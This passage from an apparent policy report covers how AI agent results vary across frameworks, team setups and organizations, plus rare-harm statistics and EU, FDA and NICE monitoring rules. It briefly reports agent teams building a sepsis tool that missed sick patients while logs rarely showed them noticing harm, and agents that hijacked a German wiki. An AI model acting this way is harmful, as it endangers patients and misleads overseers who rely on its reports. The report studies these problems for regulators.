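Meta-regression suggests that frameworks matter more than models, though chance could account for part of the difference. For the number of steps, the framework explained 64% of the variance in r between configurations and the model family explained 10%. But the 119 configurations are spread over 43 frameworks, so many frameworks have only one or two results. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels at random, the shuffled labels still explained 33% on average. The real labels clearly explained more than the shuffled ones for only seven of the 13 quantities.

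Model family has only six categories, so chance would explain perhaps 4% of the variation. If we subtract chance from both figures and rescale them so that a perfect explanation still counts as 100%, framework explains about 46% of the variation in the number of steps and model family about 6%. For errors followed by more errors, framework explains 17% and model family 18%. For four other signals, including testing after a change, only model family explained more than chance would. Most frameworks appeared with models from a single family, so the regression cannot fully separate the effects of framework and model family.

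Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more convincing. Three models each ran in six to eight frameworks, and the framework explained between 17% and 90% of the variation in measures of what the agent did. These comparisons don't test whether the behavior predicts success, but they show that a company that keeps its model and changes the framework may get an agent that behaves quite differently. A trial that freezes the version should therefore freeze both the model and the framework.

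### Why a configuration is not an organization

All 126 configurations worked on the same 500 problems, without colleagues or customers. Two insurers that bought the same configuration would count as one study here, although their files, staff and rules about what the agent may do could differ greatly. The τ of 0.17 therefore measures how much products differ on one set of tasks. Results could vary much more or much less between organizations that use the same product.

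The 126 results are also less independent than they look. One framework accounts for 33 of them. Any peculiarity of the 500 problems would affect all the results, so adding configurations would not reveal it. For instance, Ma and colleagues warn that the agents had full access to the tests, which may have changed how much testing they did. And developers chose which configurations to submit to the public leaderboard, much as organizations choose whether to volunteer for a trial.

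### One agent or nine

Organizations also decide how many agents to use and what each one is responsible for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a nine-agent team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test data, and nobody else, would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit. In the other task, they had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views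 but contain little misinformation, and these two goals also conflicted.

| Model | Drop in sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent | Drop in share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

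On the sepsis task, the average drop was 27 points and the standard deviation between models (τ) was about 23 points, so results from five models give almost no basis for predicting the drop for a sixth. The drops on the news task were similar enough that chance could explain the differences. Mythos Preview had the largest drop on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company could not have learned from the news task that its team would build a dangerous sepsis tool.

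Whether the arrangement matters more than the model also depends on the task. Across six arrangements, including some meant to make teams safer, the arrangement explained about 16% of the variation in safety on the sepsis task, while the model explained 5%. On the news task, the arrangement explained 6% and the model 24%.

Teams did worse partly because each agent kept to its own piece of the program. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to find that it was missing sick patients. In a regression, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, although the researchers had not randomized those behaviors. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the project manager write down the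 safety requirements.

### One agent for everybody, or one each

In an office, the agents may also work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who had to share something scarce. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

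| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for code changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

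Small differences in workflow changed these gaps a good deal. When each patient's information arrived over several calls, separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with 57% of the clinic's patients, compared with 93% for the single agent. When patients gave all their information in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%. Opus 5's separate agents improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, better than the single agent, after the researchers told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Two clinics using the same model could easily differ by this much.

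Measuring agents one at a time can miss such differences. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to choose a service. Each group received either one random number that all nine agents shared or nine different numbers. The full set of numbers was the same in both conditions, and with two of the models the agents chose each service about equally often overall, so averages for individual agents would have looked nearly identical. The groups still got markedly different results because agents with the same number tended to make the same choice and crowd one service.

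All these results come from simulations, some of which the researchers designed to make the goals conflict. The results show that the arrangement can matter a great deal, but we cannot infer from them how much it matters in a typical firm.

### No incidents in 10,000 tasks

Serious harms are harder to generalize about because most sites will never record one. Suppose 20 insurers each let an agent settle 500 claims, and none of the 10,000 claims leads to a serious harm, such as a leak of medical records. If the claims are independent, the highest rate p that is compatible with this at 95% confidence solves

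(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tasks.

But claims at one insurer share settings, data and staff, so a flaw that causes one leak will probably cause others. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11. The 10,000 claims then carry as much information as about 910 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 3/910, or 0.33%. An insurer that gives the agent 100,000 claims a year would have to allow for up to 330 leaks instead of 30.

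The higher bound is rough, because the chance of seeing no leaks also depends on how the risk is spread across insurers. Suppose the agent leaks records in 2.3% of claims at one insurer in seven and never leaks them elsewhere. Then ρ is 0.02 and the average rate is 0.33%, but there is about a 5% chance that the agent never leaks records at any of the 20 sampled insurers. If the risk is spread more smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is only about 0.13%. A regulator who sees no leaks at 20 insurers cannot tell which pattern is right, so a cautious regulator would use 0.33%.

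As with caseworkers and their files, adding insurers helps more than adding claims per insurer. Collecting 50 claims from each of 200 insurers would lower the bound to about 0.06% without increasing the total number of claims. The regulator also needs another source for ρ, since it can't be estimated from a set of zeros. If ρ were 0.05, the bound for the original 20 insurers would be 0.78%.

### Pooling sites that have no events

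The usual random-effects method needs an estimate and a standard error from every site. For rare harms, analysts generally compare two groups with an odds ratio. If a and b are the numbers of tasks with and without harm when the agent is used, and c and d are the same numbers when it isn't, then

log odds ratio = log(ad / bc), with standard error √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

If either group has no harms, the logarithm is undefined and the standard error is infinite. Analysts often add 0.5 to all four numbers to avoid this, but the correction can create a spurious effect. Suppose a firm records no harms in 1,000 tasks with the agent and none in 200 without it. After the correction, the odds ratio is 0.2, as if the agent had prevented 80% of harms. Pooling 20 such firms would give a result 3.6 standard errors from zero, a highly significant benefit even though no harms occurred. *Meta-analysis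 with zero-event studies* warns that an arbitrary correction can even reverse a result, especially when the groups differ in size.

Heterogeneity is also hard to detect with so few events. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, note that random-effects analyses of rare events often estimate the heterogeneity parameter τ at zero, which reduces them to the common-effect model.

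A beta-binomial model avoids the correction by working with the counts themselves. It assumes that each site has its own rate of harm, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ, and that the number of harms in n tasks then varies by chance around that rate. The variance of the count is

nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where the part in square brackets is the design effect. Zero is now just one of the possible counts, so every site contributes. Mathes and colleagues applied such models to 60 trials of two kinds of heart bypass surgery. In 35 of the trials no patient in either group had a stroke, and the conventional method had to leave those trials out.

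The standard beta-binomial model pools all the treated groups and all the control groups separately, so it does not account for which patients were randomized together. Mathes and colleagues propose a version that keeps each trial's two groups linked, and it gave similar results in simulations. All the models had little power in simulated reviews with a median of only three trials. The models also allow the treatment's effect to vary only indirectly, so they do not provide the τ that a regulator would want.

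Exact methods calculate probabilities from the possible outcomes instead of using a normal approximation. For example, if an agent makes no difference and five harms occur across two groups of equal size, the chance that all five fall in the agent's group is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Sites without harms add nothing to this calculation, though they are evidence that the harm is rare. Analysts can include them in the comparison by using the difference in risk instead of the odds ratio, but *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* cautions that this approach has low statistical power.

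### The dispute over rosiglitazone

Such choices decided whether a widely used diabetes drug looked dangerous. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski used a common-effect model to pool 42 trials of rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, and reported that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Heart attacks were rare, occurring in about 0.7% of patients, and most of the trials had not been designed to look for them.

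Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, repeated the analysis with other reasonable methods.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Death from cardiovascular causes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 42 trials | P = 0.03 | P = 0.06 |
| Only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference | P = 0.01 | P = 0.03 |
| 54 trials, including those without events, using the difference in risk | P = 0.06 | P = 0.16 |

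Almost all the estimates pointed toward harm, and the choice of method mainly changed whether they were statistically significant. In the stricter set of comparisons, the risk of a heart attack was 0.21 percentage points higher, or one extra heart attack for every 476 patients. The interval ran from 0.01 to 0.41 points, so the true increase could be as small as one in 10,000 patients or as large as one in 244.

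A large trial that could have settled the matter was already under way. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, says the European regulator had asked for the trial, called RECORD, in 2000. It randomized 4,447 patients. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. The FDA had restricted the drug but lifted some of the restrictions in 2013, stating that the trial's data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007 (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The FDA (2015) later ended the remaining safety program. But RECORD did not refute the original finding either, because its interval includes both a 43% increase and no increase.

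*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) changed the results again by using individual patient records obtained from the manufacturer. In 26 of the 29 trials that earlier analyses had included using only summary data, the records showed more heart attacks than the summaries had. With the fuller data, the estimated increase in the odds of a heart attack was 17%, with an interval from an 8% decrease to a 51% increase. The evidence was clearer for heart failure, where the odds rose by 54%. Thirteen years of argument about statistical methods had been partly due to incomplete counts, which no method of pooling could have corrected.

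### Sites that look harder report more

Organizations will count the harms caused by AI agents even less evenly than drug companies count heart attacks. What a regulator sees is

reported rate = true rate × share of harms detected

Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.2% of tasks at each of two firms. One firm audits carefully and finds 80% of the harms, while the other finds 20%. They report rates of 0.16% and 0.04%, and a random-effects model would treat that fourfold gap as a real difference between firms. A regulator that punishes high reported rates will therefore punish the firm that audited more carefully.

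In the sepsis experiment, teams of agents tested their programs less than single agents did and missed more patients. Srinivasan and colleagues found evidence in the logs of only about 27% of the ordinary teams' runs that any agent had seen harmful results. The figure was 7% on the news task and zero with Mythos Preview. A regulator who relied on the agents' own reports could have mistaken the teams for the safer arrangement.

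Finding no harms is also weaker evidence of safety when firms miss some of them. If the 20 insurers would notice only half of all leaks, the upper bound rises from 0.33% to 0.66%. Firms can estimate how much they miss by planting known errors among the files their staff review. If a firm catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 points. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, but planting errors takes much less work than searching thousands of ordinary files for a harm that may not be there.

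Randomizing tasks within each firm solves part of the problem. If staff detect the same share of harms with and without the agent, that share cancels out of the ratio of the two harm rates. But an agent usually leaves a complete log and a caseworker doesn't, so the agent's mistakes may be easier to find. Graders would need the same material for the agent's work and the caseworker's.

### What is known about agents in real use

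There is little published evidence about harms from agents outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026, one involving the AI company Hugging Face and one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The wiki incident happened in the spring but became public only in September. Such cases prove that a harm is possible, but estimating its rate also requires knowing the number of tasks in which it could have happened.

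The studies with good denominators were not done in the field. Ma and colleagues' logs can be split by configuration but not by the organization using the agent, and the two studies of agent groups took place entirely in simulations. The Microsoft 365 experiment recorded use separately at 66 firms, but it measured time spent, not mistakes. None of these sources can supply the ρ of 0.02 in the insurance example. A vendor whose customers all use the same agent could probably estimate it from its own logs, if the customers had agreed on what counts as a harm and looked for it equally hard.

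## What regulators can collect and combine

A vendor has little reason to organize such a count unless a regulator or a large buyer requires it. By late 2026 the United States, the European Union and England all had rules or proposals for collecting evidence on AI systems already in use. They differ in who must report, whether anyone counts uses as well as failures, whether reports share a format, and who may combine them. All four affect whether a regulator can estimate how much an effect varies between organizations.

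### The least a site has to send

A regulator can calculate the effect and standard error that pooling requires from just four counts per site. Suppose an insurance organization finds mistakes in 180 of 900 files without the AI tool and in 135 of 900 files with it. The error rate is 5 points lower with the tool, and the standard error, before any allowance for caseworkers, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 900 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 900) = 1.8 points

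All this fits on one line of a spreadsheet, along with the software version, the dates and a note on how the organization chose which files the tool checked. The organization doesn't have to share any customer's record.

If the organization leaves out the files handled without the tool, the regulator has an error rate of 15% but can't estimate the tool's effect. Error rates would still vary between organizations, but a high rate might only mean that the files were harder. If the organization also leaves out how many files were handled with the tool, the regulator knows only that there were 135 mistakes, which could have come from 900 files or 90,000.

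### Incident reports

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The high-risk category includes many AI medical devices and software for hiring or credit scoring, and the provider is the company that sells the system under its own name. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two for infrastructure disruption. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

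National authorities must pass every report to the European Commission, so one body could see them all. But providers don't have to state how often customers used the system. If the Commission received twelve reports about one product and three about another, the first might be more dangerous, have more customers, or have customers who look harder for mistakes.

The reports are also split between two channels. Makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and report deaths and injuries under the medical device rules. A full record of one hospital warning system would therefore require matching reports from both. US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but these reports also lack a count of uses. Such reports arrive quickly, but without that count no statistical method can turn them into a rate.

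### Europe's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the AI Act could produce better data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use. A provider that did this thoroughly would count uses as well as failures. But the stated purpose is to check that the system still meets the act's requirements, so nobody has to compare results with and without the system.

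The original act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2, 2026. The European Union dropped this requirement in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organizations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. This flexibility is reasonable, since a hiring tool and a heart monitor fail in different ways. It has little effect on pooling results across one vendor's customers, provided the vendor keeps each customer's results separate. But it could make pooling across vendors impossible, because each vendor may define an error differently or report a single average for all its customers. The Commission could still include the spreadsheet line described above in the voluntary template.

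The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Type of system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside assessment under listed EU product laws, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

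Lawmakers did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check have both been postponed, so the two articles probably have little practical effect yet.

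Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If one firm installs a hiring tool in November 2027, the vendor can later sell the same design to hundreds of others without meeting the requirements. The products with the most customers would be the most useful for estimating τ, but they could be the last to produce any data. Vendors would also have a reason to avoid large improvements.

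The insurance tool in this report's example would probably not be covered at all, because the act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not checking claims files for mistakes.

Public authorities that use a listed high-risk system generally have to register it in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. A regulator could choose trial sites by drawing a random sample of these authorities from the database, instead of relying on the vendor to pick them. Private firms don't have to register as users.

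### What the FDA has asked

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. The topics included performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessing a device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions by the count in Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026).

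The paper sorts devices by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Before sale, a company would test its device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use, which the FDA loosely compares to how physicians train and qualify. After sale, the company would monitor higher-risk devices more closely. The agency describes several ways of monitoring, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it has not specified how much scrutiny applies at each level of risk.

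The most important question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterward. A good argument for this is that effects differ between sites, and companies can seldom test a device at many hospitals before selling it. With the insurance example's figures, three sites would give an estimate of the average effect with a standard error of 2.5 points and almost no information about τ. Thirty sites would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points and give a usable estimate of τ.

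But thirty sites help only if regulators can use them to estimate what would have happened without the device, and ordinary monitoring doesn't allow that. The first customers are also unlikely to be typical, and Opower's were not. If a regulator agrees to wait for evidence, it may never get it. The FDA's advisers wanted another American trial of ticagrelor after approval, but the agency did not require one. Allowing sales before the evidence is available would be much safer if the company had to install the device at its first hospitals in random order, as Veterans Affairs did with colonoscopy software, and if permission to sell lapsed when the results failed to appear.

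The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance several years later.

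### Updates that leave the product legally unchanged

The FDA already has a way to handle software updates. In a predetermined change control plan, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, before Congress explicitly authorized them.

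EU law similarly counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers can describe planned changes in their technical documentation.

Both approaches suit AI better than a fresh review of every update, but they make it harder to pool results. A product can keep its legal identity while forty hospitals run five versions of it, and analysts who group results by product name could mistake differences between versions for differences between hospitals. Recording the version with each result prevents this and takes almost no effort.

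A badly written plan could also let quality decline gradually. If it allows each update to catch up to one percentage point fewer mistakes than the version before it, five successive updates could all pass and together lower the share of mistakes caught by five points. The maker should compare each update with both the previous version and the version the regulator reviewed. A plan could also name several sites for these tests, because a maker that always tested at the same university hospital would learn nothing about how an update's effect varies between sites.

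Devices that use generative AI can also change in ways the device maker doesn't control, because many of them run on a general-purpose model that another company may update at any time. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The law firm Katten notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model too.

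If twenty products run on one model, an update to it could make all of them worse in the same week. Each maker would see the decline only in its own product and might blame its customers' data. A regulator that knew which version of the model each product used, and when that version changed, could spot the shared cause. This is a good reason for one body to hold at least those records.

### Sentinel and analysis without moving records

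For drugs, the FDA has a better arrangement than incident reports. The 2007 law that let the agency require trials after approval also obliged it to build a system for finding safety problems in existing health records. That system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009. Participating insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA has a question, its analysts send them all the same program, and they run it and return summary tables.

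For example, dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, went on sale in the United States in 2010, and the FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. These reports couldn't be used to compare bleeding rates with those for warfarin, the older drug, and doctors may have been quicker to report bleeding with a new drug. Data from the Sentinel pilot covered all the new users of both drugs, and bleeding was no more common with dabigatran, though this comparison didn't adjust for differences between the patients. In a later and more careful FDA study of older Americans, dabigatran caused more bleeding in the gut than warfarin but less in the brain.

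A program of this kind can collect from each partner everything needed for pooling, but the records usually don't show whether AI was used. Insurance claims, for example, show that a patient had a colonoscopy, but usually not whether software analyzed the video. Each partner is also so large that its combined results would hide differences between hospitals. A version of Sentinel for AI would need hospitals to record the AI system and version in their own records, and it would need separate results for each hospital.

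### England's four-year recommendation

NICE has gone further than the FDA or the EU in tying permission to evidence. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) recommended six colonoscopy systems for use in the health service for four years while their makers collect data. These include GI Genius, the system Veterans Affairs tested. Four other systems remain limited to research, as does all use in people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome.

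The health service pays for the software from its ordinary budget, and the companies arrange the money for the studies. The companies must confirm that they have agreements to produce the evidence. NICE will check every year that the work is on schedule and can withdraw the recommendation if it is not.

NICE wants three kinds of results: the adenoma detection rate by type and size of polyp, the rate of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, and the effect on patients' later care. These match the gaps in the trials fairly well. NICE is uncertain whether the software helps doctors find more large adenomas.

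The scheme has a natural denominator, because hospitals count every colonoscopy, but it may lack a common analysis. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* is explicitly "not a study protocol". NICE prefers randomized trials for comparing treatments but will consider other designs, and each company is responsible for its own data. Six companies could therefore submit six analyses with different comparison groups. They could avoid this by using the same data source. In a draft of the plan, NICE pointed to existing colonoscopy registries, including England's National Endoscopy Database. If analysts linked such a registry to pathology results and recorded when each hospital installed which system, they could compare each hospital that had installed a system with those still waiting for one, and estimate τ for each product.

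Researchers often count the cancers found within three years of a colonoscopy. After four years, only patients examined in the first year would have complete results on that measure. These cancers are also rare, so NICE will probably have to decide in 2030 with good evidence on polyps but weak evidence on cancers.

### Which schemes could produce an estimate

| Scheme | Who has to report | Count of uses | Common format | Who can pool | Best realistic result |
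|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US incident reports | Companies that sell the system | No | Shared definitions of an incident | Authorities | Unlinked reports |
| EU monitoring (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Up to the provider | Voluntary template, due by September 2027 | Mainly the provider | Error rates by customer |
| FDA change plans | The device maker, as its plan requires | In tests of updates | Separate for each product | Mainly the maker | Effect of an update, by site if the plan requires it |
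| FDA discussion paper | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None yet |
| Sentinel | Partner insurers and health systems, under contract | Yes | Yes | The FDA and its analysts | Random-effects estimate, but seldom for AI |
| NICE | Six companies | Yes | Named outcomes, no protocol | NICE, after four years | Random-effects estimate, if hospitals' results stay separate |

Only the last two could show how much an effect varies between sites, and neither has yet done so for an AI system. Article 72 covers far more products than NICE does, and data collected under it could also show this variation if providers added a comparison at each site. A provider could do that voluntarily by switching the system on for a random half of cases during a customer's first month.

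### Pooling patterns instead of records

An effect and a standard error from each site aren't enough to predict the effect at a new site with an unusual mix of patients or files. Analysts normally want individual records for that, but privacy law or the sites' own lawyers may forbid sharing them. MetaHunt, a method Shi and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses summaries instead.

Each site first estimates how the effect depends on characteristics of the people or files, using whatever software it likes. It sends the analyst that fitted function, fᵢ(x), and a short description of the site, such as its country and its users' average age. Shi and colleagues then assume that every site's function is a blend of a few basic patterns:

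fᵢ(x) = πᵢ₁g₁(x) + πᵢ₂g₂(x) + … + πᵢₖgₖ(x)

The weights π at each site are zero or more and add up to 1. In the insurance example, there might be two patterns. In a fully electronic office, the tool prevents mistakes in 8 of every 100 long files and 4 of every 100 short ones. In a fully paper-based office, it adds mistakes to 2 of every 100 long files and makes no difference to short ones. An office that is three-quarters electronic has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the tool would prevent mistakes in a net 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 2 = 5.5 of every 100 long files and 0.75 × 4 = 3 of every 100 short ones.

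To find the patterns, the algorithm discards functions that resemble no others and averages each remaining function with its close neighbors. It picks the most extreme of these, then repeatedly picks the one that differs most from those already picked. It then works out each site's blend of the patterns and learns how the blend depends on the site's description, so it can make a prediction for a new organization from that organization's description alone.

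For the prediction interval, the analyst sets some sites aside, predicts their results from the others and notes how large the errors are. If m sites are set aside, the 95% interval extends on either side of the prediction by the error that ranks

0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up

from the smallest. That rank exists only if m is at least 19. An analyst who sets aside 30% of sites therefore needs 64 of them. Shi and colleagues used 100 in their simulations, and the intervals contained the true value 98.4% of the time. For the 36 Many Labs samples they had to use a variant that takes turns setting sites aside. With six insurers the method would be hopeless.

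Shi and colleagues report that MetaHunt's predictions had smaller errors than those of a model fitted to everyone's individual records, although that model gave narrower intervals. If the site descriptions are uninformative, MetaHunt predicts roughly the average across sites, which is a sensible default.

The method predicts what a new study would report, so if every site sends a biased before-and-after comparison, the prediction will be biased too. It also assumes that the new site is interchangeable with the old ones before anyone looks at their descriptions. This may not be true if the old sites volunteered for the trial. The method needs at least one site close to each basic pattern, so it cannot recover the paper-based pattern if no paper-based office took part. Sites protect privacy by not sharing records, but a very detailed function fitted to a few dozen patients might still reveal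 something about one of them. A regulator should therefore set a minimum number of patients per site.

### Testing for decline after installation

Most AI medical devices have no public plan for detecting declines in performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites an earlier review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. Some of the other 91% may have monitoring that the reviewers couldn't see, and some of the published plans may not be followed. Even so, the figure suggests that the FDA could not currently count on manufacturers to have useful data if it asked for them.

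Dolin and colleagues argue that checks by clinicians are too occasional and informal, and that averages can hide a decline in one group of patients. They want tests with known error rates. The first would look for changes in the data. The mix of patients may shift, a disease may become more common, or the same symptoms may come to mean something different, for instance after a change in treatment. If something has changed, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount δ:

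z = (performance before − performance now − δ) / standard error

Suppose the claims tool caught 80% of 500 known mistakes when an insurer installed it and catches 70% of 500 a year later, and the insurer can tolerate a drop of 5 points. The observed drop exceeds that limit by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so z is 5/2.7 = 1.8. If the true drop were 5 points, a drop at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time. With 100 known mistakes each time, z would be 0.8 and the insurer would miss the problem. But if twenty insurers with 100 known mistakes each saw the same drop, z for their combined results would be about 3.7.

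A single hospital often can't tell whether a model's performance has declined only there, perhaps because of a new scanner, or everywhere after an update. The two call for different responses, which is a strong reason to pool monitoring results. Dolin and colleagues treat monitoring mainly as a task for a single model in use. If each site reported its change in performance and a standard error, a random-effects model could separate local declines from widespread ones.

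Frequent testing increases the chance of a false alarm. A site that tests every month at the 5% level has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit false alarms across many tests, but these need more data to detect a real decline. Data are already scarce because somebody has to establish the right answer in each case. In colonoscopy, for example, a pathologist examines the polyps that doctors remove but not the ones they miss.

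Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to systems that make predictions. They exclude generative AI, which is the subject of the FDA's paper. A free-text answer can be wrong in many ways, so graders would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

### Cost, secrecy and small sites

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements partly because late standards would have raised the cost of complying. Cost is a fair objection to requiring every organization to study every case, but regulators can estimate variation between sites by asking many sites for a little data each. If each of the 40 organizations in the insurance example checked a quarter as many files, its standard error would double from 2 to 4 points. The standard error of the average would rise only from 0.7 to 0.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between organizations.

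Vendors may fear that rivals will learn who their customers are and where a product fails. But a regulator doesn't need source code or training data to pool results. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, and lets them see source code only when they need it and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. A regulator could publish the average, τ and the prediction interval, and withhold the list of sites. This wouldn't reassure a vendor with only three customers, since anyone in the industry could guess who they are, but τ can't be estimated with much precision from three sites anyway.

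The burden on small sites is a harder problem, because a rural clinic may have nobody who can extract four counts from its records. Exempting all such clinics would leave out the places where an AI system may work differently, like the Thai clinics with poor lighting. It would be better to pay for data collection at a random tenth of the small sites and give each of them ten times the weight when estimating the average for all sites.

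In return for its data, each small site would also get a steadier estimate of its own effect through partial pooling than it could get from a few dozen files alone.
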